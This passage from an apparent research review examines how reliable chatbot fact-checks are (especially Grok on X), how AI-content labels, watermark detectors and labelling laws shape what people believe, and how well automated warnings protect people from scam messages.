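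Few systems other than chatbots confirm true claims. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 29% of those by Snopes, another such site, ended in a true or mostly true verdict. On X, volunteers write Community Notes about posts and rate one another's notes. Notes rated helpful appear under the post, but only if they call it misleading, so ordinary readers saw none of the 2,981 notes that vouched for posts in the sample. A user who doubts a true post therefore usually has to ask a chatbot if she wants quick confirmation.

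Readers often have to take Grok's answers on trust. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no support. Naming sources matters more for a public bot than for a private opinion, since a named article would let readers check whether Grok had found real reporting or was repeating other posts on X.

### Who sees the answers

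Accurate answers improve public belief only to the extent that people read them. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. The largest category was general requests for information (36.6%), followed by requests to verify something (17.8%). Renault and colleagues reported a lower share of verification requests (7.6%), probably because the two teams defined and identified them differently. About 77% of the users tagged Grok only once in the sample, and its replies usually reached few people beyond the person who had asked.

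In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. That is one request for roughly every 19,000 views. Some viewers will have read a reply to someone else's question, but most probably never saw one.

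Community Notes reach everyone who sees the post, but there are few of them. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample carried a visible note, and the sample contained about 30 Grok answers for every such post. Notes tend to go to popular posts, so the posts with a visible note had 5.3% of all the likes. Many notes also arrive late. When a post that users had asked Grok about did receive a note, volunteers typically wrote the first one about half an hour after the first question to Grok, and others then needed time to rate it.

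If Grok draws volunteers away from Community Notes, it could make the public worse informed even while it helps the people who ask. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This method cannot separate Grok's launch from other changes at the same time, and three months is a short baseline. Bobek and colleagues found that questions to Grok about a post didn't predict whether volunteers would later correct it. Both findings could hold, since volunteers could lose interest in Community Notes as a whole without avoiding the posts people ask Grok about.

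Grok, in turn, reads Community Notes. Before a note appeared under the airport video, 34% of Grok's replies treated the damage as real, although some of them named the wrong airport. Sometimes Grok confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Two users asking at that stage had about a 45% chance of getting opposite answers. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, and its replies became more accurate, though some still called the video real.

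The same thing happened in the 2026 war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran. According to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave correct answers that cited professional fact-checkers. When a chatbot cites fact-checkers, it passes on their work to someone who hadn't seen it. This is useful, but it means that people who ask before anyone has investigated get the least reliable answers.

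### Pictures of real events

The best-documented recent error concerns a photograph of the state dinner that Trump hosted for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. The next morning, a picture spread on X in which Musk, seated at the leaders' table, appeared to balance cutlery on his finger. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, found that somebody had altered a genuine photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images. The altered version had visible flaws, such as Tim Cook's warped face.

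Novak asked Grok whether the picture was real, and Grok said it was. It described the table, the guests and Musk's tuxedo, and explained the cutlery as a casual gesture. When Novak asked a final time, Grok replied that it was sure. ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised the picture as altered, and Gemini pointed out that the fork and spoon looked fused together. Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

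If Grok's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer, it went wrong by relying on details that the forger had not changed. Grok wrote that the people, clothing, room and moment all matched the documented event, but they matched because the forger had started with a photograph of that event. These details were equally likely in the original and the altered picture, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were not evidence either way. Only the altered parts could settle the question, and Grok explained those away. Comparing the picture with the original photograph, which was available online, would have exposed the fake.

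Grok had made the same mistake a year earlier with another AI-generated video, which appeared to show buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing after an Iranian strike. DFRLab found that Grok relied on accurate reports by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that strikes had taken place. Confirming that an event happened won't expose a fake video of it. Access to the news makes chatbots much better at checking written claims, but it can also make them more confident that a fake picture is real.

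People often test a doubtful answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Novak's second and third questions drew out more detail but no new evidence, and a user could easily have mistaken the extra detail for a more careful check. Asking a different chatbot would have helped, at least for anyone who took the contradiction seriously.

Full Fact's list of errors from its 2026 trial includes the same kind of fakes, along with some others. Most entries involve pictures or videos. Four models, including ChatGPT and Grok, accepted an AI-generated image of Earth that supposedly came from the Artemis II mission, a real flight around the Moon. Grok and two others accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. But in many cases the footage was genuine and the chatbot got the place or time wrong. Grok and ChatGPT both said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv.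 Three Gemini models and ChatGPT said that a London march from September 2025 took place in May 2026, when the same movement held another march. An AI detector wouldn't help with these, because nobody had generated or altered the footage.

The chatbots also made errors about written claims, though fewer. Grok said that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused Britain of losing its "moral compass", and later denied that he was mayor. That later mistake, and several others, came after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. Grok kept accepting the human-chain picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept giving the wrong date for the march. Even after a fact-check is published, a chatbot still has to find it and recognise that it is about the same image.

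### Errors without an error rate

These cases show that several kinds of failure happen, even when the chatbot sounds confident and gives a plausible explanation, but they don't show how often. Journalists and fact-checkers look into items that have already caused confusion, and a chatbot's mistake makes a better story than another correct answer. Full Fact's trial has no published total, and Novak's case is a single picture. Another attempt with that picture might have had a different outcome, since the replies about the airport video varied.

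Tests with a fixed list of questions produce error rates, but those rates depend on the list. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten falsehoods in January, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines is more useful than the rate from either test, because people who don't ask a chatbot often search the web instead.

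Both tests used only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. In DeVerna's experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 never endorsed a false headline, so it would have done very well on such a test, yet it didn't help its readers.

Full Fact has since begun a more systematic test that avoids part of this problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied in all four nations. Users would have little reason to doubt such an answer, and could miss a benefit or a deadline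 by relying on it.

Which accuracy rate applies also depends on what people ask. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% of the answered questions were about whether a factual claim was true, and only about 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic, the kind of question Grok got wrong in the news stories. The true share of questions about pictures is probably higher, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct". Someone who suspects a picture would more naturally ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and the search would have missed those questions unless they also contained one of the chosen phrases. The accuracy figures for written claims don't apply to questions about pictures.

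For now, it makes sense to trust chatbots more on widely covered claims than on breaking news. Indicator, which tracks the posts that attract the most requests to Grok, advises strongly against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict, even though research suggests that it is more often right than wrong over large numbers of posts. Grok and Perplexity mostly agree on claims like a doubtful statistic that newspapers have covered for a week. But for a picture posted an hour ago, there may be no fact-check yet for the chatbot to find, and the news reports it does find may describe a real event that the picture doesn't show.

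## What do people conclude when there is no warning, or an all-clear?

Most of what people see online carries no verdict. A post that a system has checked and found nothing wrong with usually looks the same as one nobody has checked. People still draw conclusions from the missing warning, though in surveys the effect is small and part of it reflects sound reasoning. They go wrong when they overestimate how much a platform checks, or when they assume that a check for AI-generated content is also a check of the facts.

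### The implied truth effect

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed people news headlines, with a fact-checker's warning on some of the false ones, and compared their judgements with those of people who saw no warnings. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan put the results on a common 100-point scale in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 3.2 points and raised belief in the others by 1.1. Both effects grew in a second experiment with larger warnings, but the gain for unlabelled headlines was again about a third of the loss for labelled ones.

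The readers were partly right. A headline without a warning has either passed a check or never had one, and because it may have passed, it is somewhat more likely to be true. As with a detector's all-clear, the size of the increase depends on the share of false headlines that escape a warning. Suppose half of all headlines are false. If fact-checkers catch 90% of the false ones, an unlabelled headline has a 9% chance of being false. If they catch 10%, the chance is still 47%. A reader who sees a few warnings and assumes that the platform catches 90% when it catches only 10% will underestimate that chance by almost 40 percentage points.

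Readers rarely know that share, and platforms seldom tell them. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that have already spread and that they can disprove, so a false story that is new, local or hard to disprove is more likely to go unlabelled. It then gains as much credibility from the missing warning as a true story does.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding "verified" labels to some headlines eliminated the implied truth effect, presumably because a headline with no label then looked unchecked. But this takes more work, since somebody has to check the true stories as well as the false ones.

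### The same effect for AI labels

Platforms now label some AI-made pictures, and researchers expected this to make unlabelled pictures seem more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the implied authenticity effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in Instagram's style. Six had real news photographs, and six had AI-made or AI-altered images that fact-checkers at the news agency DPA had examined. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three randomly chosen AI images, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

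Each label lowered the ratings of images that carried it by about 9 points out of 100, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points, about a fifth as much. The table shows the results for real and fake images separately.

| Images | Number each person saw | Change in rating | Was the change in the right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, labelled | 3 | −9 points | Yes |
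| AI-made, unlabelled | 3 | +1.1 points (not detectable) | No |
| Real | 6 | +2.4 points | Yes |

The labels moved people's ratings about three points closer to the truth, averaged over all twelve posts. Only the ratings of unlabelled fakes moved away from the truth, and by so little that it could be chance. The study was too small to show whether unlabelled fakes really gained less than real photographs.

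If anything, the participants believed the unlabelled images too little. Six of the nine were real, so someone who knew the design should have raised the estimated chance that any one of them was real from 50% to 67%. The participants didn't know the design, and their ratings rose by about two points. But this result depends on the researchers having labelled half of the fakes. If a platform labels one in twenty fakes, even a two-point rise is more than the missing label justifies.

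The largest test, described in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, had a similar result. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts, and labelling only some of the AI media made the rest seem more authentic.

*It Works When It Works* found that seeing labelled AI images had almost no total effect, because two influences cancelled out. The labelled images made people more inclined to think that a later, unlabelled AI image was authentic, but they also made people more sceptical in general. Suppose, for example, that a user starts out thinking that one in ten images in her feed is AI-made. After seeing several labels, she decides that the share is higher, perhaps three in twelve, but that the platform labels two of those three. That leaves ten unlabelled images, one of them AI-made, so she is as suspicious of an unlabelled image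 as before.

The balance between suspicion and reassurance will depend on the audience. Pawelczyk's participants had to say twelve times whether an event had really happened, so even the group without labels was probably already suspicious. The labels may therefore have added little suspicion, which would make their reassuring effect easier to see. People scrolling through a feed are less wary, so a label may do more to remind them that fakes exist. Even when the two effects nearly cancel out, general scepticism does harm because it also leads people to doubt real photographs.

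### How "made with AI" becomes "false"

In the German study, anyone who took "AI-generated" to mean "this didn't happen" was almost always right, because the AI images came from a fact-checker's files. But whether an image is AI-generated is a separate question from whether the event it shows happened. A newspaper can illustrate a true story with a generated picture, and a liar can put a false caption on a real photograph.

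Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) studied this difference with a survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts, six for each combination of real or AI-made image and true or false claim. One post with a real photograph falsely claimed that a new species had appeared in Chernobyl. Another used an AI-made image to report, correctly, that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI-made image. A third group saw incorrect labeling on a third of the images, with some AI-made images unlabeled and some real photographs labeled. Both groups with labels read that the platform used a system to mark images that might be AI-made.

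The results fit the idea that people simply treat a label as a sign that the claim is false. The researchers had also considered that labels might make people think harder, either about every post or only about the labelled ones. With labels, people rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often, judging them correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. They also became less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Belief in true claims with real photographs didn't detectably change.

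Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity score, where zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, that is a drop from about 59% to 58% correct. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that the labels didn't help.

In the survey, people who saw labels were no more inclined to answer "false" overall than people who didn't. They doubted labelled posts more and unlabelled posts less. The survey therefore doesn't quite support the first half of Sandra Höltervennhoff's statement, in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate".

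The survey's design put labels at a disadvantage in one respect. Half of the claims with AI images were true, so a label carried no information about whether a claim was true, and relying on it could not help. The researchers had found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. News agencies still rarely illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures. In today's news feeds, a labelled image of a dramatic event therefore probably comes with a false claim more often than not, and treating the label as a sign of falsehood would work better than it did in the survey. It will become less reliable as legitimate uses of AI images spread.

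The other side effect, that labels may make people less wary of unlabelled posts, matters more now. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Even perfect AI labels would therefore leave about three-quarters of its caseload unlabelled, including genuine footage with the wrong place or date, and people may become less wary of that too.

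Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may take an AI label as a warning because they dislike AI content in general, or see no good reason for a real news story to need a generated picture. Half of the 18 people in their focus groups said they would view content more negatively if it had an AI label. Users may also assume that a platform wouldn't bother to label something harmless. People also sometimes read more into a label than it states. In a 2024 experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief even in true news headlines, partly because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article.

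People discount labeled text in the same way. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt gave 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation. The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology when the survey ran in mid-2024, and growing familiarity may have weakened the discount since then.

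The wording of a label matters in some studies and not in others. In the German experiment, "AI-generated" lowered ratings as much as "Misleading" did. An American study by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, found that "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated" (0.27 against 0.14 standard deviations). In *It Works When It Works*, people learned from labels how an image had been made, but the labels didn't change whether they thought it was true. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but none of these studies found an effect large enough to decide most people's judgement alone.

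Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that the system had flagged their own images. The new wording sounds less like an accusation, but it also gives viewers less information.

### Users can't see how good the labelling is

A missing label is informative only if the system catches most AI images, so a careful user would want to know how many it misses. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that people can't tell. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without labels, compared with 72% in the group where some labels really were missing. About half of each group thought they had seen real photographs wrongly labelled, which was also true for only one group. The questions may have suggested these errors to people, but the two groups' answers were still nearly the same.

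People relied on the labels even when they doubted them. People shown labels with errors were more inclined to take unlabeled AI images as real and to believe the false claims that came with them. *It Works When It Works* likewise found that a label persuaded people that AI had made an image whether or not it had. Three-quarters of the people in the survey who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

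### What "no watermark found" excludes

Someone who goes to a checker has a better chance of learning what a negative result means, because the checker can include an explanation. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading a picture generated by Grok to Google's SynthID checker when it opened to the public in October. The site reported that it had found no watermark and that AI from one of Google's partner companies was unlikely to have made the picture. It added that the picture might have come from another company's tool, or from a partner's tool before that partner adopted the watermark. All of this was correct, but Novak expects that plenty of people will see that there is no watermark and conclude that a picture is real.

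A negative result makes it much less likely that the file came straight from a recent version of a partner's tool. Besides the exceptions that the site listed, the file may have had a mark that later editing destroyed, and the result has no bearing on whether the caption is true. How much it should reassure someone depends on the share of fakes in circulation that carry a readable mark, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

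Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the Gemini app, tells users that if the check finds no watermark, Google AI didn't create or edit the file. Yet the page warns that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations and that a very small edit may not carry one. It also says Gemini can recognise only Google's watermarks, while Google's public detection website also reads those of OpenAI and other partners. A ChatGPT picture could therefore get an all-clear from Gemini and be flagged by the website.

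Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's history, have a similar gap. Taking a screenshot removes them, so their absence proves almost nothing.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, and it has exposed fakes that spread widely. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in a picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). But a chatbot can misreport a correct result. The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a photograph of an activist's arrest that the White House had altered to make her appear to be crying. Gemini first reported that Google's AI had been involved, then called the image authentic on a second attempt, and on a third said that Google's AI hadn't made it.

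Schenk (2026) later found one cause of such contradictions, which he described in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. When he uploaded real and AI-made files to Gemini one after another, it repeated its result for the first file each time he asked about the next. If the first was a real photograph, Gemini also gave the AI-made file after it an all-clear. Google fixed the fault in July after Schenk reported it. Until then, anyone who checked several pictures in a single chat could have been falsely reassured, with no sign that anything was wrong.

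Even a correct detection can produce a false all-clear for part of a picture. Novak had Gemini create an image of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When asked about it, Gemini correctly identified the image as AI-generated or edited, but described it as a genuine photograph from March 2024, taken at a named golf club, with Grimace added. Novak could not find any such photograph. A reader would have believed the more important claim, that the two men had met there, while knowing that Grimace was fake.

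The category "Made or edited with AI" covers both a wholly invented scene and a genuine photograph with a retouched sky. In October 2026, Full Fact reported that Google's detector had put five images shared by politicians in this category, although the people who posted them said they weren't made or edited with AI. Their word doesn't prove that the detector was wrong, since people may not know what their phone or a colleague's software did to a picture, but Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests a real fault. A politician with a genuine photograph then faces the opposite problem from the one in the rest of this section, because the public has learned that a detected watermark is close to proof, and "edited" is easy to hear as "faked".

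### The padlock

The padlock in web browsers was an earlier kind of all-clear. For years, browsers showed it next to the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. It meant that nobody between the user and the site could read or change the traffic, and that the browser had reached the domain in the address bar. Many people took it to mean that a site was safe, though the owner of the domain could still be dishonest.

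In May 2023, Google's Chrome team explained in *An Update on the Lock Icon* why it was replacing the browser's padlock symbol. Only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood what the padlock meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, displayed it because they used HTTPS encryption. In autumn 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, which suggests settings and doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy. It kept its "not secure" warning for sites without encryption.

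The broad reading was once more reasonable. When encryption was rare and a certificate took money and effort to get, mostly banks and established shops had padlocks, so a padlock was some evidence that a site was legitimate. Free certificates then made encryption nearly universal, and fraudsters could get them as easily as anyone else. The padlock still meant that the connection was encrypted, but it was now almost no evidence that the site was honest, and users had no way to notice the change.

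The closest equivalents to the browser padlock today are positive signs such as a "no watermark detected" message or the "captured with a camera" note that YouTube adds to some videos. Each is a true statement about a narrow property. A camera note doesn't rule out a staged scene or a photograph of a screen. Chrome's remedy was to stop showing the padlock, which nearly every site had earned, and flag only unencrypted sites. That works because a browser can test every connection for encryption. An image checker has no equivalent test, because it can't tell a real photograph from a fake that was never marked.

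### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers in several places now require marks or labels on AI-made content. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video it produces. Tools already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that use these tools must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

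China's rules took effect in September 2025 and cover the same four kinds of content. They require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the rules penalise people for removing labels and for labelling human work as AI-made. Platforms must check for the hidden label, and if they find none but see other signs of AI, they must tell users that the content is suspected to be AI-made.

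California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative tools have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to show users any such provenance data.

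Even under these rules, a missing label won't mean "not AI". In the EU, providers must put a mark in the file, but viewers learn about it only if a platform or a checker reads it. Content from before 2 August needs no mark, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Act exempts tools that only assist with ordinary editing and don't substantially change the material. Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, notes an exemption for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication, which will cover much of what newspapers publish. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to private individuals who post deepfakes for their own amusement. In China, users can ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. California's law doesn't cover text or smaller companies.

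The California rule on checkers may add to the confusion, since it only requires each company's checker to recognise that company's own output. A user could get accurate negative results for a suspicious picture from five companies and still not know whether it came from a sixth, or from a model that somebody runs at home. People can download image generators and remove the code that adds a watermark, which a law that applies to companies does little to prevent.

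Those gaps matter most for the images that do the most harm. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI-made images, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are meant to deceive. Honest users and mainstream tools follow the labelling rules, so 85 of the harmless images get a label. The deceivers try to avoid labels, and only two of their images get one. The platform can truthfully report that it labels 87% of AI images, even though it has labelled only 20% of the deceptive ones. A user who hears the 87% figure would reasonably worry less about unlabelled images, although eight of the 13 unlabelled AI images are meant to deceive.

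## Do automatic warnings protect people from scam messages?

Most people heed a correct scam warning. Protection fails more often because the scam triggers no warning, a checker wrongly labels it safe, or the fraudster has already won the victim's trust.

### Where a verdict enters, and who decides

Software can judge a message at several points between the sender and the loss of money.

| Point | What the software does | Who decides |
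|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Removes the message before delivery | The software |
| Banner or browser warning | Warns beside a message or in front of a web page | The user, who can usually continue |
| Phone alert | Flags a suspicious text or call as it happens | The user |
| Phone block | Ends a call or locks a setting | The software |
| Chatbot | Answers a question about the message | The user, who must first think of asking |

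Filters provide most of the protection against scam messages. *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's figure that its filters stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Scams that get through have already evaded one detector, so they are likely to be harder to recognise than the average scam.

Phones have recently gained more features that protect against scams. Google's Scam Detection, which looks for signs of fraud during calls, was available on Pixel phones and the Galaxy S26 series by September (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*). In October, Google announced that its Gemini model would warn Android users about suspicious messages, and that phones would protect banking details during screen sharing (Moon, 2026, *Android will use Gemini to warn you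 about scammy messages*). Some of the new features take the decision away from the user. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that phones will end calls from people who pretend to be a bank.

A chatbot's scam warning is the easiest kind to miss, because a victim who believes the story has no reason to ask whether it is a scam. *AI can answer almost anything but can it spot a scam*, a test of ChatGPT and Gemini by the security company F-Secure, gives the example of someone who asks how to pay a tax bill at a Bitcoin ATM. That person wants directions, so the chatbot has to detect the scam without being asked.

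### How many people heed a warning

*Use of Warnings for Instructing Users How to Detect Phishing Webpages* describes an experiment in which 360 online workers decided whether to log in on ten web pages, two of them fraudulent. Between 94% and 98% complied with the warnings, whether Chrome's own or one of two new designs. That looks far higher than the fifth to a third of people who accepted verdicts that contradicted their own judgment of faces and videos, but it includes people who would have avoided the page anyway. Participants in an experiment also lose almost nothing by leaving a suspicious page, whereas real users may badly want to reach it.

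Even if everyone obeyed them, warnings would protect only the people who get them. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Wirsz, Wang and colleagues found that Chrome's on-device checks detected only 14% of phishing websites. With no other protection, even 98% compliance would keep people off only about 14% of the sites. Chrome also uses lists of known fraudulent sites, so its overall protection is better, but detecting more sites would still help much more than raising compliance from 94% to 98%.

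Without a warning, people are quite vulnerable to a well-made scam message. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 people in which about 12% clicked the link in a control email, compared with 54% for personalised phishing emails, whether human experts or an AI had written them.

Explanations can make warnings more useful. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) tested warnings on 750 people and found that well-constructed explanations by language models reduced clicks on phishing links at least as much as explanations by people. Lists of suspicious features worked better on real phishing, while counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the verdict to change, were better at reducing false positives. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), 150 people saw either generic or explained warnings,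 and those who saw the explained ones also recognised phishing better when no warning appeared. But Morales Flores and colleagues cite an earlier spam study in which explanations didn't improve accuracy and sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the reader can check.

### What false alarms and misses teach people

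Research on automation finds that people respond less to warnings after many false alarms, and that after many misses they trust the system less when it gives no warning and check more for themselves.

In an online experiment, 510 people each sorted 20 emails with the help of a phishing detector that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The detector's mistakes were all false alarms for some people and all misses for others. Some participants were shown the detector's accuracy as a percentage, and some learned after each email whether they had been right.

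People agreed with the detector less often when its mistakes were false alarms than when they were misses. When the 60% detector's mistakes were misses, people agreed with it more than was warranted, unless they got feedback. This is probably because people can recognise many false alarms, such as a flag on a message they were expecting, but a miss looks the same as a correct all-clear. Outside a laboratory, people may discover a miss only after losing money, and many never learn which of the messages they ignored were scams.

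Feedback improved people's accuracy, but telling them how accurate the detector was did not do so by itself. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, found a similar result in two earlier phishing experiments. Feedback brought both the trust people reported and their behaviour closer to what the detector's reliability justified, while telling them its accuracy raised only the trust they reported. That fits the experiments on faces, in which stated accuracy rates barely changed how often people followed a verdict.

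Frequent warnings can increase or reduce trust, depending on their accuracy. The University of Arkansas's *Phishing for Billions*, an account of two studies by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler, reports that regular warnings from a very accurate tool made people trust it more, while repeated false warnings made them sceptical. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment in which accuracy influenced 438 students' responses more than any other feature of the warnings. More accurate warnings helped the students catch more threats and raise fewer false alarms themselves, and made them less anxious.

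In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) gave 489 people generic tips, flawless advice about the particular email, or advice with occasional mistakes, as expected from an AI. Specific advice worked better than generic tips, but its errors could reduce people's accuracy.

### Chatbots as scam checkers

Results vary widely between tests of chatbots, mostly because the tests use different kinds of scams and different genuine messages. Lu and Butler (2026, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*) gave four models the text of 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit and asked whether each looked like a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of them. LLaMA 3.3, a smaller open model from Meta, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations. Mistral Fraud, which was trained specifically to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the ordinary conversations.

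The 0.5% is probably too favourable, because the harmless texts came from a collection of people chatting about general topics, and such chats look much less like scams than genuine bank alerts or delivery notices do. The genuine messages in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) included some that people had submitted as screenshots and others that someone had doubted enough to ask about. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1 caught 92% of the scams but recognised only 58% of the genuine messages as genuine. Several smaller models recognised fewer than 5%. The best overall score was about 65%, partly because the models also had to pick out a third group of messages that expert annotators couldn't classify. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

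Access to outside information helps more than a better prompt. *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents SmishX, a checker for text messages that uses GPT-4o. It follows each link to its final destination, looks up the web address's registration date, reads the page and compares it with the real site of the company named in the message. On 1,200 real messages, it missed 0.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the legitimate ones. Without the outside checks, it wrongly flagged 7.4% of the legitimate ones, including 20 of the 70 that contained links. Shortened links look suspicious even in legitimate messages, and a checker has to follow them to find out where they lead.

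General antivirus tools don't fill this gap. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from the scam messages on VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 70 security products. Of these links, 22,344 had never been analysed by any of the products, and 64% of the rest had never been flagged.

Scams that rely on conversation are harder to detect than those that rely on links. Models caught nearly all of the fake postal notices and road-toll demands in Lu and Butler's data, because fraudsters reuse the same templates. They did worst on "wrong number" scams, which open with a friendly message that seems meant for someone else. A person who really has the wrong number could send the same text, so no checker can be sure from the first message alone. In this collection, reports of scams that depend on a reply grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for those that depend on a link. Some of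 that growth may come from more people using the forums.

### What people do with the answer

Few studies have looked at what users do after a chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with 125 Americans, 50 of them aged 65 or older. Each person judged five phishing texts and five legitimate ones, then read SmishX's explanations and judged the texts again. Accuracy rose from 71% to 93% overall and from 71% to 94% among the older participants. The largest gain was on legitimate messages, where accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

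SmishX was right about all ten messages. To see what people did when it was wrong, the researchers wrote a phishing text that SmishX would label as legitimate, and showed it to another 50 people along with the original ten. Before reading the verdict, 24 of them recognised the text as phishing, but 18 of those 24 changed their minds after reading it.

People therefore gave up a correct answer 75% of the time. In the first experiment, the verdicts also cut people's mistakes by 75%, from 28.8% of judgements to 7.2%. People seem to have been no better at resisting the bad verdict than the good ones, though one crafted message is not enough to measure this precisely. They had little basis for rejecting the bad verdict, because SmishX reports what lies behind a link, which a cautious reader can't see without opening the link, and 78% of the first group never opened the detailed report with the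 evidence.

In Morales Flores's experiment with 295 people, access to a chatbot made no difference to how accurately they classified four emails. Those who could consult GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, classified 70.8% correctly, compared with 72.5% for those without it. Nearly everyone with the chatbot just asked it to classify the emails. Yet those with access were about twice as likely to report having learned something (37% against 19%).

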